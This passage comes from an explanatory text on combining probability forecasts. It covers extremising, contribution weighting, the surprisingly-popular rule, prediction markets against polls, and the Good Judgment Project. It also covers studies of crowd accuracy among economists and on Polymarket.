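Neither kind of average can go outside the range of the individual forecasts, even when the combined evidence justifies it. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random. Two forecasters each see one flip of it land heads, then estimate the chance that it is the two-headed coin. Heads is twice as likely with that coin, so each forecaster says 2/3. The right combined forecast is also 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips, because two heads double the odds twice, from even to 4 to 1. The forecasters report 2/3 either way, so no formula can give the right answer in both cases using the reports alone.

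The coins also show why an average of well-calibrated forecasts tends to be underconfident, meaning too close to 1/2. When the forecasters watch different flips and both see heads, their mean forecast that the coin is two-headed is 2/3, but the probability given both flips is 4/5. When one sees heads and the other sees tails, their mean is 1/3, but the coin cannot be two-headed.

Extremising corrects for this by pushing the combined forecast away from the middle. The usual method is to raise its odds to a power a:

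extremised odds = (combined odds)^a

If a is 1, the odds stay at 2.41. If a is 2, the odds are squared to 5.81, a probability of 0.85. If a is the number of forecasters, here 3, the result is the product of all their odds, which is 14, or a probability of 0.93. That last forecast is right if the three people started from even odds and each then saw entirely separate evidence.

Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, distinguish two causes of underconfidence. First, probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. Someone who ought to say 0.95 can err downwards by a lot but upwards by at most 0.05, so random errors pull the mean towards 0.5. These errors don't bias the median in this way, and arguably don't bias the mean of the log odds either. Second, people know their own evidence is incomplete and avoid probabilities near 0 and 1,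 although others in the crowd may have the missing evidence. This affects the mean, the median and the mean of the log odds.

When everyone has the same evidence, no forecaster holds information the others lack, so extremising to account for such information makes the forecast overconfident. Suppose the three forecasters all read the same report and 0.71 is the right probability. Squaring the odds then raises the expected Brier score from 0.207 to 0.229. If they hold separate evidence and 0.93 is right, squaring lowers it from 0.114 to 0.069. In this example, moderate extremising improves the score more when the evidence is separate than it worsens the score when the evidence is shared.

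*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* explains that extremising should move a forecast away from the prior probability, which is the probability before anyone saw their particular evidence and need not be 0.5. Suppose all three forecasters know that events of this kind happen 80 per cent of the time. The person who says 0.8 has seen nothing informative, and the other two have seen evidence against the event. If their evidence is separate, the right combined forecast is 0.47, lower than any of the three. Squaring the odds would move the forecast the wrong way, to 0.85.

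Analysts choose the power that would have worked best on past questions. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested an extremised geometric mean of odds on data from over 1,300 experts. According to *aggregating forecasts*, a summary on LessWrong, this method had a better Brier score than the mean or the median, and the best power lay between 1.161 and 3.921. For the three forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, powers in this range give a combined forecast between 0.74 and 0.97. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the power is an extra number the analyst has to choose, and a value that suited one set of questions may not suit the next.

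The best power also differs between crowds. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues report in *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) that the Good Judgment Project used 1.5 for its ordinary teams and 1.32 for teams of its most accurate forecasters. A likely reason is that the better forecasters had already found more of the evidence, so their forecasts needed less adjustment.

### Giving some people more weight

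A track record can show whose judgement deserves more weight, but weighting people by their past scores rewards those who happened to answer easy questions. In *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, Budescu and Chen instead measure each person's contribution to the crowd, which is the difference between the crowd's score on past questions with and without that person.

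Suppose nine people give an event a probability of 0.2 and it happens. The squared error of their mean is 0.64. A tenth person who says 0.7 raises the mean to 0.25 and lowers the squared error to 0.5625. That person's contribution is positive because they disagreed with the crowd when it was wrong, although 0.7 is not an outstanding forecast. Budescu and Chen ignore people whose contribution is negative and weight the others in proportion to their contribution.

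They tested this on data from a public website where 1,233 volunteers had forecast 104 current events, using only the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions. They forecast each event with weights calculated from all the other events. Converted to Brier scores, equal weights scored 0.163 and contribution weights 0.117. Weights based on people's own past scores did much worse than equal weights, at 0.227. About 60 per cent of the gain from contribution weights came from dropping the people with negative contributions.

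This test used later events to set the weights for earlier ones, which a real forecaster can't do, so Budescu and Chen also forecast 90 new events, updating the weights as each event was decided. The Brier score fell from 0.164 to 0.121, and the weighted forecast did better on 71 of the 90 events, but on average it did worse on the 16 economic ones. The published version, *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (2014), covers almost 200 events and replicates the findings with economic forecasts from the European Central Bank.

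Weights are only as good as the records behind them. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, explain how estimated weights can add noise. For two unbiased judges with typical errors s₁ and s₂ and a correlation r between their errors, the best weight on the first judge is:

weight = (1 − r·s₁/s₂) / (1 + (s₁/s₂)² − 2r·s₁/s₂)

Suppose two judges each have a typical error of 10, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The plain average of their forecasts has a typical error of 9.7. But in a short record, one judge's typical error may by chance appear to be 10 and the other's 12. The formula then gives the first judge a weight of 1.29 and the second a weight of −0.29. The resulting combination has a true typical error of 10.4, which is worse than either judge alone.

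Huang and colleagues propose a statistical test for deciding when to trust a set of weights. The default assumption is that the plain average is better, and it is rejected only if the judges' records make it implausible. In their simulations with short records, the test made fewer mistakes than cross-validation, a common method that tries out weights on cases not used to fit them. The Good Judgment Project had unusually long records, and its algorithm gave the most accurate member of its ordinary teams about 16 times the weight of the median member.

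New forecasters have no track record, but they may have explained their reasoning. Karvetski and colleagues used a language model to score more than 55,000 written explanations from the tournament on sixty features, such as the use of statistics on similar past events or a tendency to oversimplify. They kept only ten or twenty of the first thirty forecasts on each question. The crowd forecast improved when they chose forecasters whose explanations scored well on average over the season, but choosing the individual forecasts with the best explanations did little, especially when the forecasts were combined by taking the median. The scores identified poor forecasts better than excellent ones, and poor forecasts have little effect on a median.

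Past accuracy was still the better guide to a forecaster's skill. Its correlation with accuracy in the following season was 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the explanation scores. The season averages also included explanations that people wrote after the forecasts being combined. Someone choosing forecasters at the start of a season would have less text to use and might see a smaller gain.

### Asking people what others will say

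A majority can be wrong when only a minority has the crucial fact. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule for such cases that needs no record of people's past accuracy. Each person answers a question and predicts how other people will answer it. The rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

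One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people think of Philadelphia because it is large and famous. Suppose 65 per cent say yes and expect most others to agree. The 35 per cent who know the right answer also expect most people to say yes, because they can see why the mistake is tempting. If people predict on average that 78 per cent will say yes, then "no" gets 35 per cent of the votes, more than the predicted 22 per cent, so the rule correctly picks "no".

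McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, observes that many standard methods choose the most popular answer after adjusting for people's confidence. The adjustment doesn't help if those who wrongly say yes are as confident as those who know better. MIT, where the rule was developed, reports that it made 22.2 per cent fewer errors than picking the answer with the highest average confidence.

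The rule depends on an informed minority who understand why others are mistaken. It can fail when a minority holds a false belief that the majority has barely heard of. If 10 per cent of people believe a false rumour, but people predict on average that only 3 per cent do, the rumour is surprisingly popular. Forecasts are also harder for the rule than geography questions, because often nobody knows the answer yet.

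In 2019 Asa Palley and Jack Soll published a related correction for averages of numerical estimates, which can overweight shared information. When everyone has seen the same public figure, each person sensibly gives it some weight, but the average then gives it too much, because many people's combined private information is a better guide than one person's.

Suppose everyone has read a published estimate of 100, the truth is 130, and people's private information averages 130. If each person weights the two sources equally, the mean estimate is 115. Each person then predicts the average of other people's estimates by taking the midpoint between the published figure and their own estimate, so the mean prediction is 107.5. The simplest version of the correction adds the 7.5 difference between these means to the mean estimate, giving 122.5. Adding twice the difference would give 130, but the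 analyst would need to know that people gave their private information a weight of one half.

With probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and a mean prediction of 0.65 for other people's estimates, the same correction gives 0.75. Unlike ordinary extremising, it uses evidence about how much information the crowd shares. It has no effect if people repeat their own estimate when asked about others, and it can move the forecast in the wrong direction if they predict others' estimates badly.

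### How a market sets a price

Prediction markets combine judgements through trading instead of a formula. Most use a continuous double auction, in which traders post the prices at which they will buy or sell. A trade happens when a buyer and a seller agree on a price, and the latest price serves as the forecast. Someone who thinks a contract trading at 60 cents is worth 70 has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. People who think it is worth less than 60 have a reason to sell.

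This works poorly when few people trade, because the latest price may be days old. The economist Robin Hanson designed an alternative, the logarithmic market scoring rule, in which a computer program always offers to trade. For a yes-or-no question, it sets the price of a "yes" contract that pays one dollar at:

price = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts that traders have bought, and b determines how far each purchase moves the price. With b at 250 and a starting price of 50 cents, buying 100 "yes" contracts raises the price to almost 60 cents. Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,300 forecasters to one of the two designs and compared the designs' accuracy on 147 questions. The automated market was more accurate, particularly on questions that attracted few traders.

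Prices need adjustment before they can serve as probabilities. If a contract pays out in a year and safe savings earn 4 per cent, even a certain dollar is worth only about 96 cents today. Bookmakers' odds include a margin, which must be removed. Odds of 2.50, 3.30 and 2.80 on a home win, a draw and an away win correspond to 40.0, 30.3 and 35.7 per cent, which add up to 106. Dividing each by 1.06 gives 37.7, 28.6 and 33.7 per cent. This method assumes that the bookmaker takes the same proportional margin on every outcome, which may not be true.

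### Is the price the average belief?

A prediction market's price need not equal the traders' average belief, though people often call it the crowd's probability. Manski (2005) shows this in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, using a model in which traders are indifferent to risk and so stake their whole budget whenever the price differs from what they believe.

Suppose three such traders have equal budgets and put the event's probability at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. At a price of 67 cents, the two with the higher estimates spend everything on "yes" and the third spends everything on "no", which costs 33 cents. The two together buy as many contracts as the third, so the market balances. The price settles at the share of money backing the event, which is two thirds here, although the mean belief is 0.70.

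The gap can be much wider. At a price of 0.5, half the money belongs to people who think the event is more likely than that, but their estimates could be 0.51 or 0.99. Manski proves that at a price p the mean belief can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². For a price of 0.5, that means between 0.25 and 0.75. For a price of 0.95, the range is only 0.90 to just under 1.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply that few people stake everything on a small advantage. They consider traders with logarithmic utility, for whom a given percentage change in wealth matters equally at any level of wealth. These traders bet in proportion to their wealth and to the gap between their belief and the price, so the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. The price is 0.70 if the three traders have equal wealth, and 0.725 if the one who believes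 0.8 has twice as much money as each of the others.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also considered traders with other attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread over about ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the mean belief. The gap between price and mean belief was larger for traders indifferent to risk. It also grew when beliefs were more scattered, especially for very likely or very unlikely events. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, by Steven Gjerstad, likewise finds that both risk aversion and the distribution of beliefs affect the price.

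Wolfers and Zitzewitz checked whether the market price was close to traders' mean belief, using data from the eve of the 2004 US presidential election. A contract on George W. Bush traded at 55 cents, and 62 per cent of people in polls thought he was the likelier winner. Under each of the assumptions they tried, the mean belief that fitted both figures was close to 0.55. But the check assumes that traders had the same beliefs as the general public, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz's models predict the smallest gaps between price and mean belief when prices are near 0.5.

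Attitudes to risk can also produce the favourite-longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes happen less often than their prices imply and likely ones more often. In these models, traders with little aversion to risk push prices towards 0.5, while very cautious traders can produce the opposite bias. If a market has shown a stable bias, an analyst can correct its prices with the same power formula used for extremising.

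The Marginal Revolution post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's argument a red herring. It argued that the case for prediction markets is that prices predict events well, and that Manski had not offered a better way to combine what traders know. This is a fair reply for someone who only wants a forecast, because the mean belief is usually underconfident and a price that differs from it may be more accurate. Manski's warning matters more to someone who wants to learn what the traders believe.

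### Markets against prediction polls

The Good Judgment Project ran prediction markets and prediction polls side by side. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 2,400 people and 261 events over two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned people to trade in a continuous double auction or to answer polls, either alone or in teams. The teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

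The market price was more accurate than the plain mean of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. Whether markets or polls are more accurate therefore depends on how the poll answers are combined.

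*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) made a closer comparison by using the same people for the market and the poll. In a market with 535 participants, traders had to state their own probability estimate before placing each order. The table shows how each step in combining these estimates affected accuracy on 113 questions. The Brier scores are on the doubled scale, where answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.5.

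| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain mean of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Using only the most recent 20 per cent | 0.249 |
| Also weighting by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| Also extremising, with a power of 2 | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the price and the fully adjusted beliefs | 0.210 |

Removing old forecasts and weighting by past accuracy produced about 90 per cent of the improvement, and extremising produced the rest. The difference in accuracy between the adjusted beliefs and the market price could be due to chance, but the average of the two was significantly more accurate than the price alone and did better on 85 per cent of the questions. The traders' stated beliefs therefore contained information that the price did not fully reflect. The average was no more accurate than the adjusted beliefs alone. The traders could also see the market price when they stated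 their beliefs, so this was not a test of a poll without a market.

A market may do worse if it has few traders and the information is complicated. In laboratory experiments under those conditions, Healy and colleagues (2010) found that a double auction was less accurate than an iterated poll, in which people state their estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise.

In the tournament's final season, Atanasov and colleagues compared team polls with automated markets on 136 questions. They tested each method with ordinary forecasters and with an elite group, most of whom had finished in the top 2 per cent in an earlier season. The Brier scores are again on the doubled scale.

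| Crowd | Automated market | Team polls, full algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters (over 400 in each) | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Elite forecasters (122 and 139) | 0.173 | 0.156 |

The polls scored slightly better in both rows, but the difference was not statistically significant. The elite crowds were about 21 per cent more accurate than the ordinary ones, although less than a third of the size. Even a plain average of the elite forecasts had a Brier score 15 per cent lower than the full algorithm's score with the ordinary crowd. The choice of forecasters mattered more here than the choice between a market and a poll, or between a simple and an elaborate formula.

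## Do crowds forecast better than individual experts?

A crowd forecast is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. Whether it is more accurate than an expert's forecast depends on the expert. As in Galton's competition, nobody knows beforehand which expert will be most accurate, so a fair comparison uses an expert the analyst could have picked in advance, either at random or for a good record.

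### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA's tournament had roughly 100 to 150 questions a year. On 1 September 2011, for example, forecasters had to estimate the probability that Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership within four months, which it did not. Forecasters could change their probabilities as news came in, until a question closed.

Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, led the Good Judgment Project with Don Moore. They recruited talented amateurs instead of specialists in geopolitics. Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project, reports that the project's forecasts were 35 to 72 per cent more accurate than those of any other research team in the first two seasons. From the summer of 2013, IARPA funded no other team. But the rival teams also combined many people's judgements, so their defeat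 is weak evidence that crowds forecast better than individual experts.

The project's experiments are more informative. Researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and to take a short course in probabilistic reasoning or not. After each season they named the most accurate 2 per cent "superforecasters" and let them work together the following year. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues report in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that training and teamwork each made individuals more accurate, and that the superforecasters were by far the most accurate group.

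Forecasters were randomly assigned to training and teams, so it is fairly safe to credit both with improving accuracy. The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret, because they had good records, worked with others who did too, and knew that the project had singled them out. Luck alone doesn't explain the lead, since forecasters who had only been lucky would have fallen back to the average in the next season, and the superforecasters did not. Atanasov and colleagues found that prediction markets and prediction polls were equally good at identifying such people.

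The project is best known for the claim, reported by National Public Radio in 2014, that its top forecasters were about 30 per cent more accurate than intelligence officers with access to classified information. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because nobody randomly assigned people to be officers or volunteers. It also compares the best of several thousand volunteers with officers in general, and the best officers might have done just as well.

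The aggregation rule could also account for much of a 30 per cent gap. In the market that Dana and colleagues studied, replacing the plain mean of the traders' stated beliefs with a fully adjusted combination lowered the Brier score by 26 per cent, using the same people and questions. For a firm comparison, analysts and volunteers would need to answer the same questions on the same dates, and researchers would need to combine both groups' answers in the same way. Still, even a tie would have been notable, because the volunteers had no secret information.

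### Less noise, less bias or more information?

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built a statistical model to explain why some of the project's forecasters were more accurate than others. The model, known as BIN, starts from an imaginary total of all the evidence for and against an event. The event happens if this total, Z*, is above zero. Each forecaster picks up part of the relevant evidence, mixes it with irrelevant material, and arrives at a personal total, Z. The model then defines three quantities:

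bias = average of Z − average of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − information

If Z* has a variance of 1, information runs from 0, for someone who knows nothing relevant, to 1, for someone who knows everything. Forecasters in the model don't realise that their totals contain noise or bias, so they treat irrelevant material as evidence.

Suppose an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and an unbiased forecaster has information of 0.5 and noise of 0.5. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.232, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 per cent. Removing the noise improves the score to 0.167, while keeping the noise and raising the information to 0.75 improves it only to 0.197. In this example, the forecaster gains more from ignoring irrelevant material than from learning half of what was still unknown.

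The project's data gave similar results, according to a summary by Satopää quoted on Commoncog, a blog about business and decision-making. The researchers designed training, teamwork and the selection of superforecasters to reduce bias, but only teamwork did. All three reduced noise, and teamwork and selection also added information. As a rule of thumb, Satopää attributes about half of the improvement in accuracy to less noise, which leaves about half for less bias and more information combined. He also calls the improvement "overwhelmingly" the result of noise reduction, which is a stronger claim than that estimate supports.

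Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a summary of the same paper, adds that training reduced noise only a little and teamwork reduced it a lot. Teamwork added information mainly to short-term forecasts and reduced bias mainly in long-term ones. The researchers worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, so bias here means only expecting too much or too little change.

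These results all concern individual forecasters. In their companion paper on aggregation rules, Satopää and colleagues applied the BIN model to combined forecasts and found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and Bayesian formulas also reduced bias and made better use of the information spread across forecasters. One of these formulas relies on the fact that people can disagree wildly only if some of them are noisy, while milder disagreement may mean that they hold different evidence. The finding about markets comes from a single season, the only one with suitable control groups.

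A statistical model gives the same answer whenever it gets the same inputs, so it has none of the noise that makes one person's judgement differ from another's. A crowd whose main advantage is low noise will forecast better than its own members, but it may add nothing to the model. To add something, it needs information that the model lacks.

### Markets inside companies

Companies allow a more direct test because some pay experts to make the same forecasts as the crowd. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied prediction markets among employees of Google, Ford and Koch Industries, an industrial conglomerate (called "Firm X" in the version published in 2015). Conditions were unpromising because such markets tend to have few traders and small rewards, and some employees may have their own reasons to push a price up or down.

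Ford's prediction market forecast weekly vehicle sales with a mean squared error 25 per cent lower than that of the company's in-house experts for the same weeks, so its typical miss, measured in vehicles, was about 13 per cent smaller. This was the largest improvement at any of the three firms. Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) quotes the paper as giving a p-value of 0.104 for this gap. The result favours the market but is not conclusive, because a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in ten if the market and the experts were equally accurate.

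Google's market had an optimism bias, as one might expect when the whole crowd works for the company whose success it is forecasting. Adding more employees would not have removed this bias, just as adding more bettors would not have removed the football bettors' bias towards favourites. However, the biases at the three firms generally shrank over time, and prices were well calibrated overall.

The economist Robin Hanson, who designed the automated market described earlier, responded to the claim that these markets worked by pointing out that the companies had discontinued them, according to the blog Information Transfer Economics (2015). A company can close an accurate market for many reasons, including cost and office politics, but the managers apparently did not value the extra accuracy enough to keep paying for it.

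Public prediction markets now cover company earnings too. In *Financial Prediction Markets*, Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied contracts that pay one dollar if a company's earnings exceed Wall Street analysts' average forecast. A day before the announcement, the markets predicted 78 per cent of outcomes correctly, against 62 per cent for the analysts, according to one of the researchers in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*

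Timing probably explains part of this lead, because analysts update their forecasts infrequently, while traders can react to news until the last day. Companies also beat the analysts' average more often than they miss it. It is hard to say how much of the 78 per cent reflects knowledge about particular companies without knowing how well a rule of always predicting "beat" would have scored.

### Economists against their own average

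The Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, provides a much longer record. Every quarter a panel of economists forecasts American output, unemployment, inflation and other indicators for the current quarter and the next four. The panel has averaged about 35 members, who do not see each other's answers before submitting their own. Since the members are all experts, researchers can compare the panel's average forecast with each expert's own.

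The physicist José Fontanari and his co-authors compared panels' average forecasts with those of individual members in two studies, and were unimpressed by the averages. Reia and Fontanari found that, in almost 10,000 forecasts, the panel's average was more accurate than every member less than 2 per cent of the time, and more accurate than most members less than 70 per cent of the time. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* extended the comparison to 15,455 contests, each covering one indicator, one quarter and one forecasting horizon.

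| Forecast | Average error, as a percentage of the true value |
|---|---|
| Winner of each contest | 15 |
| Median of the panel | 19 |
| Mean of the panel | 20 |
| Economist picked at random | 22 |
| ARIMA, a standard time-series model | 31 |

Beating every individual is a demanding standard. If 35 economists had no shared bias and independent errors, their average would be far more accurate than a typical member's forecast. But it would beat all 35 in only about one contest in six, because someone would usually land closer to the truth by luck. The real panel's mean beat every member in 1.5 per cent of contests, and its median did so in 2.6 per cent. Both rates are far below one in six, which suggests that the economists shared much of their error.

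The small gap between 20 and 22 per cent supports the same conclusion. As with squared errors, the absolute error of the mean forecast can never exceed the average absolute error of the individual forecasts, so only the size of the gap is informative. If the economists had no shared bias, their errors would need a correlation of about 0.8 to produce so small a gain, according to the error formula in the section on averaging. At that correlation, a panel of 35 is about as accurate as 1.2 independent economists. The estimate is rough but plausible for people with similar training who read the same official statistics.

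The average error of 20 per cent is a poor guide to the panel's usual performance, because a few very large percentage errors can dominate an average over thousands of contests. These errors occur when the true value is close to zero. If inflation turns out to be 0.1 per cent and the panel forecast 1.1 per cent, the error is 1,000 per cent. The panel's average forecast came within 5 per cent of the truth in 58 per cent of contests and missed by more than 10 per cent in 28 per cent of them. In about 3 per cent of contests, the error was larger than the true value.

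The same problem may affect the figure for the ARIMA model. ARIMA forecasts a series only from its own past values and past errors, while economists also follow interest rates, government budgets and the news. Their lower error shows that this wider knowledge was useful, but they might not beat a model that included more of the data they use.

Fontanari and his co-authors conclude that the most likely explanation for the crowd's reputation is selective attention, because people retell the successes and forget the rest. They cite an earlier set of three experiments in which people estimated the number of sweets in a jar, the length of a strip of paper and the number of pages in a book. The mean guess was wrong by 16.5 per cent for the sweets, 1.8 per cent for the paper and 28.4 per cent for the pages, so anyone who heard only about the paper would think the crowd remarkably accurate. The best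 individual guesses were wrong by 0.9, 0.4 and 2 per cent.

This is a good explanation for the belief that crowds are almost always nearly right, and it partly explains why Galton's ox is famous. The crowd still has a smaller advantage in the economists' data. An analyst who relied on a randomly chosen economist would have had an average error about a tenth higher than one who used the mean. This modest gain takes almost no extra work once the forecasts exist.

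### A million questions

The best way to avoid selective attention is to count every forecast. In October 2026, PNAS published a study by Justin Dickerson, Hila Shinitzky, Michael Gilead and two colleagues at Tel Aviv University. They collected 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade for real money; Manifold, where they trade with play money; and Metaculus, a prediction poll. The questions covered twelve domains over ten years, with horizons from a few hours to several years.

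*The knowability of the future*, a preprint, reports in its abstract that the forecasts were well calibrated overall, a finding Tabarrok (2026) quotes with approval in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. The preprint adds that calibration was good early on, when information was still scarce. It was already good after the first quarter of a contract's life, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il in *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). Forecasts became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because participants got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

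NEWSru.co.il also reports that the forecasts were too high for events connected with military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for those connected with elections. Opposite biases like these can cancel in an overall figure. Suppose forecasters give a 30 per cent chance to each of 1,000 events in two domains, and 20 per cent of the events happen in one domain and 40 per cent in the other. The 2,000 forecasts together look perfectly calibrated, though the forecasts in each domain are off by 10 percentage points. Anyone using a price on a war or an election should therefore check the record for that domain.

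Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that calibration is the wrong standard. In a sport without draws, a market that gave every team a 50 per cent chance would be perfectly calibrated, and as useless as forecasting a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning. Decker prefers the Brier score, which one can split into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

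The analyst calculates calibration error and resolution by grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between that frequency and the frequency for all events, so it measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall frequency and equals 0.25 when half of the events happen.

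The table applies this to three imaginary markets on whether a given team will win, where half of the teams do.

| Market | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent for every team | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70 or 30 per cent, and the favourite wins 65 per cent of games | 0.0025 | 0.0225 | 0.23 |
| 100 or 0 per cent, and the favourite wins 99 per cent of games | 0.0001 | 0.2401 | 0.01 |

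Decker is right that the best-calibrated market can be the worst one. The example is less of a problem for the PNAS study, because its forecasts were not all close to the overall frequency. If events priced at 10 per cent happen about 10 per cent of the time and those priced at 90 per cent happen about 90 per cent of the time, the prices separate likely from unlikely events. If half the forecasts were in each group, the Brier score would be 0.09.

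But good resolution can also be easy to achieve. A contract that pays a dollar if a share price doubles by tomorrow will trade near zero, and the opposite contract will trade near a dollar. Both prices will almost always be close to the final payout, so a large collection with equal numbers of each would show excellent calibration and resolution, although anyone could have made the same forecasts. A test of the crowd's skill therefore has to compare its forecasts with another forecast of the same events.

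Decker made such comparisons and found that prediction markets consistently had better Brier scores than the alternatives, except for sports betting odds, which are themselves crowd signals. In geopolitics, the markets also beat ViEWS, a system at Uppsala University that forecasts deaths in combat. Decker concedes that people without a prediction market might have used forecasts other than these, so the size of the markets' contribution remains unclear. The comparisons also do not test whether combining the forecasts would be more accurate still.

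### How much of the crowd does the work?

An accurate market price may combine small pieces of information from many traders, or it may reflect a few traders who knew nearly everything that mattered. Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung examined this in *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (2026). Their data covered 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, 98,906 events and about $13.76 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025, The Jerusalem Post reports.

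Profit alone is a poor sign of skill, because among so many accounts some will make a lot of money by luck. According to LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?*, the researchers therefore compared the directions of actual trades with randomly chosen directions. Someone who trades at random will sometimes do well, but is unlikely to be on the right side as often as a skilled trader. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the ‘Wisdom of Crowds’ on Polymarket* reports that only 12 per cent of the most profitable accounts qualified as skilled.

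The researchers classed 3.14 per cent of all accounts as skilled winners. Another 0.1 per cent were market makers, who post standing offers to buy and sell. Together, the two groups took more than 30 per cent of all profits. The skilled traders tended to react first to news and push prices towards the eventual outcome, and the researchers credit them with most of the market's accuracy.

LeCompte reports that 44 per cent of the traders labelled skilled still counted as skilled on data the researchers had not used to pick them. That is about 14 times the share of skilled traders among all accounts, so the label evidently reflects something real. Still, more than half of them lost it. Some may have been lucky at first, and others may have traded too little later to show their skill.

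The skilled winners hold 3.14 per cent of the 1.72 million accounts, or about 54,000, nearly 70 times the number of usable cards in Galton's competition. They are themselves a large crowd, although one person can hold several accounts and only a few of these traders may be active on a given event. The finding contradicts the idea that a price is accurate because everyone's errors cancel. It is compatible with the idea that an open market attracts well-informed people and lets them use money to influence the price more than everyone else does.

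The other 97 per cent may still matter, because skilled traders can profit only if someone takes the other side of their bets, and the losses on that side pay for the skilled traders' research. But people who trade for reasons unrelated to information can also push prices away from the best estimate, which *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* gives as a reason why a small market of informed insiders might forecast better than a large one.

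Decker's article has some evidence on whether more money makes prediction markets more accurate. Markets with more money were not systematically more accurate, but this could be because exciting questions attract more bets and are also harder to forecast. Decker therefore looked for money that reached markets by chance. Suppose two Polymarket users take opposite sides of an even bet on an election. One also bets on the weather in New York and the other on basketball. The winner will probably spend some of the winnings on their usual markets, so chance decides whether the extra money goes to weather or basketball.

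In the short run, these windfalls changed neither prices nor accuracy. This fits the view that informed traders already keep the price near their own estimate and quickly reverse any change caused by new money. A bigger market could still help in the long run, because people may invest in better forecasting methods if they expect the market to grow.

Atanasov and colleagues similarly recommend that organisations running prediction polls identify small, select crowds instead of recruiting as many people as possible. Organisations need forecasters' track records to do this, whereas a market does some of the selection automatically because people who bet badly run out of money or leave.

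## How can a crowd add to a model, and how is that tested?

A crowd can improve a model's forecast when its members know something relevant that the model's data leave out. It can also help by using the same data better, but then a better model would do as well.

### What people know that the data leave out

Some facts are too recent to be in the data. Official figures appear with a delay, but people can react to a factory fire on the day it happens. Other facts are local or private. A salesperson may know that a big customer is about to change supplier, but the sales records will not show it until the orders stop. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that useful knowledge is scattered among many people. A market or a poll can combine that knowledge.

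People know some things that are hard to turn into numbers, such as how ill a patient looks. They can also recognise when past patterns no longer hold. A model fitted to ten years of sales predicts that next month will follow the same patterns, but someone who has read that the government is about to ban the product knows that it won't.

Meehl's cinema-going professor with the broken leg is the standard example of such knowledge. It is persuasive because the fact is certain and its effect is obvious, but most knowledge is less decisive. Suppose the professor stays at home on 10 Fridays out of 100, so that predicting the cinema every time is right 90 times. A friend instead predicts an evening at home on the 10 Fridays when the professor seems tired, and the cinema on the others. If the professor stays at home on 8 of those 10 Fridays, the friend is right 96 times. If the professor stays at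 home on only 3 of them, the friend is right 86 times and would have done better to ignore the tiredness.

Even a friend who is right on only 3 of the 10 tired Fridays has useful information but gives it too much weight. The professor stays at home on 30 per cent of those Fridays and about 8 per cent of the others, so lowering the chance of a cinema visit from 90 to 70 per cent on tired Fridays would improve the forecast.

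### Managers who adjust sales forecasts

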